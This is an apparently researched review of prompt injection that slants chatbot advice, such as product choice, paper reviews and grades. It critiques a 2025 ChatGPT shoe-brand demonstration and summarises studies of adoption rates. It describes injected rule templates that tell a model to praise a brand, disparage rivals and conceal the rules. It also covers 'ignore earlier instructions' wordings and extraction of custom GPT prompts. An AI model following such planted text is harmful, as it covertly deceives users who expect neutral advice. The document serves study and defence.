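# Lasting manipulation of chatbot answers by short injected prompts, and its effect on users' decisions

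## What prompt injection is and how it could change a user's choice

Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input so that the model follows it without the knowledge or against the wishes of the user or the operator (the company or person who sets up the assistant). The term dates from 2022, and much of the writing on it concerns theft or sabotage, such as a planted sentence that gets an assistant to forward private emails. But a few sentences on a web page, in a file or in a custom assistant can also lead a chatbot to favour one product, source or claim, and a person who wanted neutral advice may then choose differently. Finding out whether people do choose differently involves several questions, and most studies address only one of them.

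### How a chatbot's input comes together

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each one from all the text before it. When a user sends a question, the application combines it with other text into a single input. This input usually starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the user rarely sees. The conversation so far follows, along with any web pages, files or emails the assistant has fetched. Some products add saved memory, which is notes the assistant keeps about a user and loads into later conversations. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the input as a changing set of components rather than one fixed string.

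The context window is all the text a model can use when it writes its next answer. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, says this includes the system prompt, every message, the results of tools such as web search, and any images or documents. Several current models have a limit of a million tokens, enough for multiple novels. Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant lists the system prompt and notes from earlier sessions among the things that load automatically.

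The model retains nothing between answers. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains that in coding assistants, the application rebuilds the whole context for every call and sends all of it again, including old results that nobody will need. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the model rereads it each time. A web page fetched for the second question can therefore still be in the input at the tenth. The application also sends back the model's own replies, so a slanted remark in an early answer can stay in the input after the page that prompted it is gone.

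Some applications drop the oldest turns when space runs short, and others replace them with a summary. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) put fetched passages in the system prompt, where they could change with each new question. If the passages had been in the user's message, they would have stayed in the chat history. The design was meant to save space, but it also determines how long a planted sentence stays in the model's context.

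### Why instructions and data run together

When a chatbot reads a web page to answer a question, the model receives the question and the page as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with the older problem of SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command to the database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can treat a piece of input as data whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent setting. If a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs and one candidate has hidden a request for approval in theirs, the model processes both the request and the recruiter's instructions as text from which to predict the next token.

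To defend against prompt injection, applications usually tag each part of the input with its source, and developers train models to rank the sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool, so the model should follow the user's request over a conflicting command in a fetched page. Extra training of this sort raised a small model's score on conflicts between system and user instructions from 0.84 to 0.95, but its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86. The model learns to follow the ranking, and does so more reliably in some kinds of conflict than in others.

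Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models to find out why the habit fails. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were right, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's words. The style of the text mattered more than its tags. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, success rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about the source to 70% where they found the most. Those attempts tested whether models act on commands to steal, not whether they give biased shopping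 advice, but the explanation isn't specific to theft.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tags and written warnings as useful practice but says they create no hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. OpenAI has conceded much the same, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). These sources rule out a guarantee of prevention, but they don't establish how often an injection works.

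### Direct, indirect and lightweight injection

In a direct injection, the text goes straight into the chat. Early cases mostly involved users attacking the chatbot they were using, to get around its content rules or read its system prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks by someone other than the user. It introduced the term indirect prompt injection for injection through material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page, file or email. The attacker doesn't need to interact with the victim's assistant, only to put the text where the assistant will read it.

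The researchers tested planted instructions on mock applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page the user had open in the browser. The instructions steered the answers, and in most cases the model kept following them for the rest of the session. The researchers also listed undisclosed advertising as a threat. But these were demonstrations on 2023 models, and they did not report success rates or test the effect on customers' choices. In a separate trial with a code-completion tool, the effect was much weaker when the planted text was inside a larger program. The work is evidence that models could follow planted text, and continue to follow it within a session, under conditions the researchers had arranged.

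Usage varies in borderline cases. In *Breaking the Prompt Wall (I)*, Chang, Dai and colleagues (2025) got ChatGPT to praise an invented shoe brand. They class an uploaded file as direct injection because it enters through the ordinary user interface. But if an outsider planted the text in that file, the user knows no more about it than about hidden text on a web page, so "indirect" seems the better word.

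The same study shows that an injection can be lightweight, requiring a few ordinary sentences and no access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), training or servers. Greshake and colleagues had pointed out that prompt injection takes less skill and money than corrupting training data or running a computer search for strings that disrupt a particular system. Anyone who can edit a web page can attempt it, including shops with products to sell.

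### Three sources of slant

A slanted answer looks the same to the user no matter who caused it, and studies often mix the possible causes. Most people take prompt injection to mean text planted by an outsider. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the culprit as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. In this case, the user, the operator and the model's developer all want the model to ignore the text.

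Hidden instructions can also come from the operator rather than an outsider. The maker of a shopping assistant can write a preference for one brand into the system prompt, and customers will see only a helpful adviser. This can be called injection in the sense that the user doesn't know about it, but the model is following the operator, as its developer trained it to do. Better training in whom to obey protects users from outsiders, but it should also make the model follow an operator's slant more reliably. The operator also doesn't need to find a way to get the instruction to the model, since the system prompt accompanies every question. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose books with the help of chatbots that promoted sponsored titles, and every form of promotion the researchers tried shifted choices toward those titles. This is evidence that slanted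 answers can change users' choices, but not that an outsider could have produced the slant.

Users may also submit prompts that someone else wrote. They might copy a snippet from a website without noticing the extra text in it, try a prompt that strangers recommend, or follow a link that fills in the question. Greshake and colleagues call the copied-text version a user-driven injection. The model receives these words as part of the user's message, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would give them the user's authority. The attacker's difficulty is getting a person to paste the text or click the link.

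### From planted text to a different purchase

For planted text to change what someone buys, it has to reach the model (delivery), and the model has to act on it (adoption). The effect must last until the user asks the question that matters (persistence). The answer then comes out slanted, and the user picks something they would otherwise have passed over. As an expression:

P(choice changed) = P(delivered) × P(adopted, given delivery) × P(still active when the user asks, given adoption) × steering effect

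Suppose the maker of an imaginary coffee grinder, the Tarn, publishes a blog post about descaling coffee machines and hides in it a request that AI assistants recommend the Tarn. Priya asks her chatbot how to descale her machine. A few questions later in the same session, she asks which grinder to buy.

P(delivered) is the chance that the request gets into the model's input. The search has to pick this post from many others on descaling, and the software that converts the page to plain text has to keep the hidden part.

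P(adopted, given delivery) is the chance that the model acts on the request once the request reaches it, for instance by promoting the Tarn in its advice on limescale. The model might instead ignore the request or warn Priya about it. The adoption rate is the fraction of times the model acts on the request over many trials.

The third factor covers the gap between the two questions. By the time Priya asks about grinders, the post may have dropped out of the context window, or it may still be there but no longer affect the answer. The post may also be gone while the model's own earlier praise of the Tarn remains in the history. The factor would be one if she had asked about grinders immediately. If she had come back the next week in a new session, the injected request would have needed another route, such as memory poisoning, in which an assistant saves an outsider's instruction or claim as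 if it came from the user.

The steering effect is the share of shoppers who pick the Tarn after a slanted answer minus the share who pick it after an unslanted one, in percentage points. A shopper who would have bought the Tarn anyway adds nothing to the effect, and one who finds the praise suspicious and buys a rival instead lowers it. The effect therefore includes the influence of detection, which means that a user notices the answer was slanted and identifies what it promoted. The calculation has no separate factor for whether the answer is slanted, because "still active" here means that it is.

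The product is an average shift across everyone in Priya's position, so it can hide cases where the slant moved people in opposite directions. Four factors of one half multiply to only one sixteenth, and if any factor is zero, the product is zero.

### Why success at one step proves nothing about the next

Each factor takes the previous step as given, so even certain success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A small home test shows this for delivery. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, put up a fake council page about bin collections with six hidden instructions, including one to tell him that a £52 subscription was free. Two were lost when software extracted the text, and four reached the model. He asked about the bins by three different routes. Each time, the assistant gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and did not act on them.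 One page and three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that delivery can happen without adoption. One of the two lost instructions was in an HTML comment, a part of a page's code that browsers do not display. Greshake and colleagues had successfully used an HTML comment to hide text from Bing Chat's users in 2023, so delivery also depends on the software that reads the page.

Studies probably test adoption (whether the model follows planted text) without delivery (whether the text reaches the model) more often than the reverse. Most laboratory tests of indirect injection start with the planted text already in the context window. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) instead made the text compete with other documents for retrieval. Across 11 standard document collections, natural queries never retrieved planted text that hadn't been tuned for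 search, but they retrieved tuned text nearly every time. A high adoption rate in the laboratory could therefore mean almost no effect on the public or a large one, depending on how much effort attackers put into delivery. A sentence inside a page that already answers the question, like the Tarn's post, is presumably more likely to be retrieved than a stray document. Adoption also changes over time. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), newer models are less likely to follow bare commands, and attackers have moved to text that resembles social engineering.

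Some security researchers treat the stages of an attack separately. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats persistence as a separate stage and finds it in five of twelve incidents from 2024. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the AI agent OpenClaw, scores whether the agent accepts planted content and, separately, whether it then carries out the harmful action. Where acceptance was inconsistent, the researchers loaded the content in advance to measure the later action by itself. Studies of shopping advice need to separate the stages in the same way and add one more, in which a person reads the answer and decides.

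Multiplying figures for each factor from different studies wouldn't help either, because the factors affect each other. A blunt demand for praise might make a model praise the Tarn so effusively that it puts shoppers off, while a mild suggestion might often fail to change the model's answer but persuade shoppers when it does. The figures can be multiplied only if they are for the same injected text, the same model and the same type of shopper.

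## The 2025 ChatGPT demonstration: a web page, a manuscript and a custom assistant

In *Breaking the Prompt Wall (I)*, an April 2025 case study, Chang and colleagues promoted an invented shoe brand through ChatGPT. They ran three tests, using an uploaded manuscript, a web page and a custom assistant. They claim that injections that require few resources cause persistent misleading behaviour and influence users' decisions.

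All three injected prompts used the same template, a short list of rules under a heading that called them the most important ones. The shoe version had four rules: the model was to call the brand, Xiangyu's Shoes, the best in the world, describe Nike and other rivals as inferior where relevant, keep the rules out of its answers, and remember them in any situation. A sentence that merely praised a product, with no instruction to remember it, might not last as long.

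### The manuscript

For the first test, Chang and colleagues added rules to a paper's appendix. The main rule was that the work was a major breakthrough and deserved unconditional acceptance. They uploaded the file to ChatGPT-4o, said they wanted to review it for ICLR 2025 (a leading machine-learning conference), and asked for help evaluating it. The model recommended a strong accept and gave the paper five stars. The researchers describe the manuscript as "generated or arbitrarily selected", so they presumably didn't think it deserved that rating.

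They did not report a review of the same file without the rules, and chatbots tend to be generous reviewers anyway. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) made this sort of comparison with the same model in *Publish to Perish*. They asked GPT-4o to score two papers rejected by ICLR, each out of ten, five times in separate sessions. The average scores were 8.3 and 8 without hidden text. With hidden text asking for a wholly positive review, they were 8.7 and 8, and the model still listed weaknesses. A glowing review of a weak paper is therefore poor evidence that planted text had any effect. Collu and colleagues did get GPT-4o to follow their own more elaborate instructions, which they tried on 26 rejected papers.

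One way around the problem is to plant criticism instead of praise. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 ICLR submissions with a short request for high or low scores, or with no request. With no request, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 94% of the papers a score on the accepting side, while human reviewers did so 43% of the time. The request for high scores could raise Gemini's figure by only six points, to 100%, but the request for low scores cut it to zero. GPT-5-mini started at 54% and went to 100% or zero, depending on the request. Five of the ten models fell to zero when asked for low scores. Three open models barely reacted, but they also gave ratings that weren't on the scale more than half the time, so they were probably bad at following instructions.

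Keuper put the request directly before the paper's text, so this evidence shows whether models follow the request, not whether they can read it when it is hidden in a PDF. In a separate check, ChatGPT read white-on-white and tiny text in an uploaded PDF, but Google's Gemini service did not. Planted sentences can clearly determine the outcome of an AI-written review, although the strong accept in the 2025 demonstration might have happened without them.

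### The homepage

For the second test, the researchers put the shoe rules into the code of Chang's academic homepage. They turned on ChatGPT's search feature, selected the o3-mini model and asked it to find information about Professor Xiangyu Chang at his university. The answer included an unrelated paragraph praising Xiangyu's Shoes.

Even without a comparison session, the planted text is the only plausible cause, because nothing else would explain an advertisement for an invented brand in a professor's biography. The test covers both delivery and adoption in a live product. But delivery was easy here, because a search for a named professor will probably find that professor's homepage, whereas a shoe seller would need a page that comes up when strangers ask for advice.

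Researchers at the security company Tenable had already tried something closer to this. *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), an advisory published a month before the case study, describes websites that they tailored to particular searches and planted with text that altered the answers of ChatGPT 4o with search. The researchers could also show ordinary visitors a harmless page and OpenAI's crawler a different one, so a user who clicked through to check the source might find nothing wrong. The advisory doesn't give a success rate either.

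After the question about the professor, Chang and colleagues asked in the same session whether it was better to buy Nike or Xiangyu's Shoes. The model chose Xiangyu's Shoes and made up reasons about comfort, design and popularity. This is the paper's main evidence of persistence, because text the model read for one question affected its answer to another.

It's hard to tell why the effect carried over. The homepage's text may still have been in the context window, or the model's own praise of the brand earlier in the conversation may have been enough. If search was still on, the model may also have read the homepage again, in which case nothing had to persist. The question's wording also helped, because it named the brand and offered only one alternative. A shopper who had never heard of Xiangyu's Shoes would ask for a good pair of running shoes, and the researchers don't report testing such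 a request.

Tenable's later report, *HackedGPT* (November 2025), makes this kind of persistence more credible. It found that text planted through search affected ChatGPT's later replies in the same conversation. Most of the research used ChatGPT 4o, but several findings also held in ChatGPT 5. Tenable focused mainly on the theft of private data, so its tests don't cover biased shopping advice.

### The custom assistant

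The third test used a GPT, OpenAI's name for a custom version of ChatGPT that users can build and share. The builder writes its instructions and can add reference files and connections to outside services, according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025). Chang and colleagues built one called SmartShoes, described it as a helpful adviser on footwear, and put a version of the shoe rules in its instructions. They don't name the model it ran on. It gave an ordinary description of its job when they asked what it could do, but when they asked it to compare Xiangyu's Shoes with Nike, it produced a detailed table and firmly favoured Xiangyu's Shoes.

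Earlier in the paper, the researchers write that such an assistant would steer every customer to the brand, including people who want cheap hiking boots or children's trainers. This scenario is hypothetical. Neither of the two questions they report was a request for a recommendation, which is what people would use a shoe adviser for.

A web page has to turn up in the search results for each new question, but a custom GPT's instructions go into the input whenever anyone uses it. Its builder only has to attract users. According to *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), OpenAI's GPT Store ranks GPTs by factors such as user ratings and number of conversations, and shows the top 12 in each category on its homepage. A slanted adviser might still rank well, because customers who don't notice the slant may rate it highly.

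Chang and colleagues correctly say that instructions in a GPT persist across all sessions and users. This differs from the persistence seen in the follow-up question about Nike, because a GPT's instructions don't depend on anything left over from earlier turns. The test is also weak evidence of what an outsider could do, because the builder is also the operator. An outsider would have to change the instructions of someone else's assistant. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, distinguish this threat from injection through a user's prompt.

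The paper also calls these instructions completely hidden from the user. Ordinary customers won't see them, but people who try to extract them usually can. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports that carefully written prompts got 98.8% of 10,000 GPTs to disclose their instructions, and *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* puts the figure at over 80% for the most popular ones. A journalist could probably use such prompts to investigate a suspicious shoe adviser, but a customer would need to suspect something before trying them.

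### What the screenshots support

The case study's results are screenshots of single answers. Chang and colleagues give no success rates for these tests and don't say how many times they asked each question. If a planted text works one time in ten, someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Nothing suggests that the researchers picked out their successes, but even a success on the first try would tell us little, because a text that works only 30% of the time could also produce one. The paper's only success rate, 100% on more than ten models, comes from earlier research on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its developer has forbidden.

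The researchers conclude that light instructions can "consistently override safety protocols". However, one answer per question can't establish consistency, and safety filters aren't designed to block praise for shoes. The paper also gives a financial example, in which an attacker posts false praise of a company on forums and social media for a financial chatbot to find. The researchers describe the biased summary that would follow, but they did not test the attack.

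The claim about users' decisions has the least support. No shoppers took part, so the paper has no measurement of how much the injected prompts influence decisions. The effect could be close to zero for a shoe advertisement in the middle of a professor's biography, which many readers would find odd. It could be larger for SmartShoes, where customers expect praise of shoes.

The demonstration shows only what was possible in early 2025. A few ordinary sentences on a public web page got a live version of ChatGPT to promote a product that didn't exist, and when asked one more question, the model preferred that product to Nike. Someone building a custom assistant could also make it favour the product. We can't infer from these results how often current models would do the same, because OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o and o3-mini with newer models.

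### What a proper test would add

Repeating the runs would be the easiest improvement. If a planted text worked in 10 runs out of 20, its true success rate would probably lie between 27% and 73%. With 50 successes in 100 runs, the range would narrow to about 40% to 60%. OpenAI's safety bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults, requires a reported prompt injection to work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026).

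The researchers would also need clean sessions, with the same questions and the same homepage but no planted rules. Let pₖ be the share of planted sessions in which the model favours the brand at the k-th question after it reads the page, and let cₖ be the same share in clean sessions. Then:

persistence at question k = pₖ − cₖ

Chang and colleagues report one observation of the planted session, at k = 1, and no clean session to compare it with. The missing comparison may not matter much for an invented brand, because a model is unlikely to recommend the unknown Xiangyu's Shoes over Nike without an injected prompt. It would matter a great deal for a real brand, which the model might recommend anyway.

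Asking unrelated questions in between would show how quickly the difference shrinks. To find out whether the page or the model's own praise sustains the effect, the researchers could remove the page from some sessions after the first answer, and in others keep the page but replace the praise with something neutral. They would have to turn search off for the later questions so that the model couldn't read the page again. In the last question, they should also ask for a pair of shoes without naming any brand.

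To measure influence on decisions, the researchers would need people who want shoes. They could randomly assign these shoppers to sessions with or without the injected prompt and let everyone choose from the same real products, preferably with their own money. The difference between the two groups' choices would measure the prompt's effect.

### Sequels and OpenAI's response

The "(I)" in the paper's title suggests that the researchers planned a second part, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. In March 2026, the *Xiangyu Chang* page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, listed the first part as a preprint and had no entry for a second. No one seems to have directly replicated the shoe tests. The closest studies are Tenable's work on search and the research on AI-written reviews.

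OpenAI does not appear to have responded to the paper. It had known about the web-search route for some months, since Tenable sent it a full report on December 30, 2024. OpenAI acknowledged the report two weeks later but still had not fixed the problem when Tenable published its advisory on March 24, 2025.

In November 2025, OpenAI explained prompt injection to the public with an example much like the shoe test. A user asks for help finding an apartment, and text planted in one listing makes the assistant recommend that apartment regardless of what the user wanted. OpenAI said it uses automated monitors to block such text, in addition to training its models, and had not yet seen attackers use the technique widely.

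Many of OpenAI's other safeguards are meant to prevent data theft and unauthorised actions. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two of them, a warning label for risky features and a restrictive setting called Lockdown Mode, as protection against attacks that expose sensitive data. The bug bounty's category for prompt injection requires a harmful action or a leak of the user's information, so a slanted shoe recommendation probably wouldn't qualify. ChatGPT's agent asks users to confirm a purchase, but a user who believes the recommendation will confirm it.

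## How often models follow planted instructions

The shoe-brand test showed that an injection could work, but not how often. Several studies from 2026 ran hundreds or thousands of trials. Most of them measure only adoption, because the researchers put the planted text into the model's input themselves. Some of the text is meant to change the task, such as by making the model print random numbers instead of a summary. Other text is meant to bias the model's judgement within the same task, such as toward a higher grade or a particular product, which is closer to what a shoe seller would want.

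### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of an October 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public web archive. They also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan servers connected to the internet. Many of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, often in groups of near-identical cases. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

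The crawl found 9,676 of those pages, or about eight per million addresses. The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only text that used known phrases. It would miss a sentence that just calls one coffee grinder the best choice, for example. The crawl also misses pages that show planted text only to AI agents, and other ways of planting instructions, such as pre-filled links that write to an assistant's memory.

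More than half of these injections (8,894) tried to disrupt whatever AI system read the page, usually by making it produce nonsense, and about 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 1,521 aimed at reputation, by promoting content or products, demanding positive reviews or telling the model to cite the page as an authority. These 1,521 came from 139 hosts (roughly, websites), and a single host supplied almost all of the 542 demands for citation, which means far fewer people are trying this than the number of injections suggests.

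About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Most were in parts of the page's code or the server's response that browsers never display. Others used tricks such as text in the same colour as the background.

Many injections also stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found that 65.8% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained planted text in that copy. This overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because the sample leaves out any that site owners had removed before October 2025. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements. An injection that stays online longer has more chances to reach a model, but this does not mean that it keeps affecting the model's later answers.

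### Summaries of pages with planted text

To measure adoption, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection, each with its page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. They presented every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection. The models did so 81 times, or in 1.6% of trials. The format made a large difference:

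| Format | What the model receives | Injection followed | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's words, without its code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

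The researchers attribute this to clues in a page's HTML about where a sentence came from. A planted sentence may come with a style rule that moves it off the screen or shrinks it to nothing, and the model can use this rule as evidence that the sentence isn't part of the article. Converting the page to plain text deletes the rule but keeps the sentence, which then looks like any other. Length may also contribute, since a planted sentence makes up a larger share of a short plain-text page than of thousands of lines of code.

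Many of the failed runs happened because HTML and raw responses were too long for some models' context windows. The researchers warn against reading the low rates as safety, because a missing summary doesn't show that the model resisted the planted instructions. But the failures explain only a little of the gap, since without them the rate would still be only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses.

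The 3.9% adoption rate for plain text may be too low for a different reason. Conversion to plain text normally discards server headers and code comments, where many injections are, so some of the plain-text trials probably contained no injection. Those trials didn't test whether the model follows injections, and excluding them would give a higher rate.

Small models followed 4.2% of injections across all formats, and 8% in plain text. Large open models followed 1.2%, while medium-sized open models and closed-source models (those whose developers keep the weights private) followed 0.6%. The closed-source figure comes from only two models, which together followed the injection in five of 800 trials. Closed-source models also flagged the injection most often, in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for small models.

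In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. In one, the model switched to German, and in another it warned about the page but still returned the output specified in the injection. A warning does not remove the planted sentence from the context window, so the sentence can still affect the rest of the answer. An application that relied on the model's warnings would need another step to remove the instruction and query the model again.

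These rates cover a broad mix of injections, many of which obviously conflict with a request for a summary. A sentence praising a product fits easily into a summary, so models could adopt it at a quite different rate.

### Inflated grades

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text biases models' judgement. Models gave marks out of ten to 72 student papers and 72 research papers. Some copies had no planted text, while others had a demand for full marks, either one sentence or a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end. Each model graded every version ten times, for a total of roughly 40,000 trials.

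Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 raised their scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, raised its scores by nearly 20 points. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded the average for the three stronger models when the long demand was at the beginning or middle of a research paper, adding more than ten points. Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed its scores in response to any version.

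These figures are average changes in score, so they don't measure how often the models followed the planted instructions. The models could have produced a 2.6-point shift by adding a little to many grades or a lot to a few. For a student, the size of the shift probably matters more than whether the model followed the text.

The long demand had more than twice the effect of the short one on the three stronger models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. The stronger models mentioned the planted text in 1.4% of trials, and they mentioned the long version less often than the short one. But the long version also included an instruction not to mention it, so the models may sometimes have left it out because they were following that instruction. Both versions were explicit commands, so the study can't show whether a subtler request would have worked better.

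### Commands and sales claims in product choice

In 2024, open commands could strongly affect product recommendations in a live search engine. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) planted one on an invented camera's page, which raised the rate at which Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended the camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. They reported the problem in March 2024 and Microsoft added protections, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

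In a later study, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared commands with less obvious cues. They gave models a shopper's request and a shortlist in which one product met every requirement and the others narrowly fell short. They then altered the description of one weaker product by adding a command to choose it, adding a claim of high sales, or rewriting the description to attribute the product to a prestigious brand. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model picked the best product, first without the altered text and then with it.

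| Model | Open command | Claim of high sales | Prestigious brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 → 40.5 | 86.5 → 62.5 | 86.5 → 76.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.5 → 97.0 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 → 77.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5 → 88.0 | 89.5 → 71.0 | 89.5 → 84.0 |

The claim of high sales made all four models choose the best product less often, by between 18.5 and 28.5 points. The command had a very large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro but hardly any on DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 3 Pro chose the best product slightly more often when a rival's description contained a command. Models that missed the best product didn't always choose the promoted one instead. In a related comparison with GPT-4o, the claim of high sales cut correct choices by 19.5 points but raised choices of the promoted product by only 15.5.

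The same researchers also had the models choose between academic papers and between job candidates. With papers, a prestigious affiliation reduced correct choices by 10 to 38 points, while a command reduced them by at most 14. With job candidates, the command reduced correct choices more than a false endorsement did for three of the four models. The hiring results are noisy. Without any planted text, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same task ranged from 56.5% to 91% across tests, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

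Commands worked very well on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, which picked the best product 89.5% of the time without a command and 8.5% with one. The claim of high sales cut its score only from 82.5% to 66.5%.

These effects depended on the options being close in quality. When the best job candidate met one more of three criteria than the others, a command lowered GPT-4o's score from 85% to 61.5%. With a lead of two criteria, the score stayed at 99% despite the command, and the other cues had almost no effect either. Planted text may therefore matter most when products are similar, as they often are in online shopping.

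Tang and colleagues also added a warning to GPT-4o's system prompt to guard against such bias. In the shopping task, the warning cut the loss caused by a command from 12.5 points to 1.5, but a sales claim still caused a loss of 8.5 points, down from 19.5. It's easier to tell a model to ignore orders from a product page than to tell it which of the page's claims to ignore.

### A model that writes no text

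Two studies tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns only a choice, a probability or a score. Jev isn't a chatbot, but its output makes small changes in judgement easy to measure.

Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, gave Jev 510 cases in which an assistant had just read some outside material and had to choose its next action. Planted text tried to change the task by requesting a harmful action. Jev chose that action in nine cases (1.8%), although the harmful action's probability rose by 4.3 percentage points on average. When the planted text also told Jev to ignore its earlier instructions, it never chose the harmful action. In a repeat with 2,550 calls for each wording, the plain request succeeded 51 times, a more conversational wording succeeded 34 times, and the wording that told Jev to ignore its earlier instructions never succeeded. Dropping that instruction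 therefore helped the attack, but softening the tone did not.

Persuasive comments worked much better in *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026). The researchers started with questions that Jev answered correctly, then added up to ten short comments, each labelled as external. The comments could reinterpret the facts or argue for a different reading of the question, but they could not add facts, give orders or claim authority. A separate model rejected any comment that broke these rules. The comments changed 75 of 216 correct decisions to wrong ones, or 34.7%. After a stricter check of the comments, 65 of those changes still counted, or 30.1%. On five other models of the same type, the rate was between 47% and 67%.

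The restriction on new facts is important because a model should sometimes change its answer when given new facts. If a comment adds none, the right answer stays the same, so a change from right to wrong must be an error.

Another model wrote these comments, and a search program tested them on Jev, using its reported probabilities to find the ones that worked, so they don't quite count as lightweight injection. A successful attack took about 14 queries on average. Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler text, a fixed note in which an observer names a wrong answer. It changed 17.1% of decisions, compared with 1.4% for a neutral note. The note changed half of the decisions about long stories, where the model has to weigh many details, but none of the answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage.

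The 1.8% rate for a command and the 34.7% rate for persuasion are not directly comparable, so they don't show that persuasion is 19 times as effective. Wu and Lim counted only choices of one particular harmful action, while Wang and colleagues counted any wrong answer, used different questions, and first searched for effective wording.

### Whether a quiet preference works better than a command

On larger models, a quiet preference probably works better than a command, at least when the options are close. The shopping results are the best evidence because they compare both approaches on the same task. For three of the four models, the claim of high sales did more damage than the command. On smaller models, commands seem to work better. Qwen2.5-14B followed the command almost every time, and GPT-4o mini raised its grades most in response to the longest and most forceful demand.

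A likely reason is that developers can train a model to distrust commands in web pages, because web pages rarely contain legitimate commands for it. But a shopping assistant has to consider the claims and opinions about products that it finds on web pages, so it can't ignore a claim of high sales just because it came from one.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because a false sales figure gives the model a reason to prefer the product and a command doesn't. The observer's note in the second Jev study is closer to a bare preference, and its success depended heavily on the type of question. A cleaner test would plant a command, a plain recommendation or nothing on otherwise identical pages about the same product, and then ask a current chatbot what to buy.

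A small, informal test by the trade publication Search Engine World, *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, fits the same pattern. In June 2026, the testers built a review page for invented earbuds and pasted its address into 12 consumer assistants. The page contained a hidden command to call the earbuds the best available, and a visible but unsourced claim that the battery failed after about three months. Nine assistants fetched the page, according to server logs. Only Mistral obeyed the command, while Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about it. Of the eight that answered from the page, four (Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE) repeated the battery claim as fact and four repeated it with a caveat.

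The test covers both delivery and adoption in real products, but the testers ran nearly every assistant only once, so another run could easily give a different list. They also asked if there was anything they should know before buying, which made the battery claim more likely to come up. Even a careful assistant would mention a reported battery fault, but it would also say how weak the evidence is.

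### Developers' own figures

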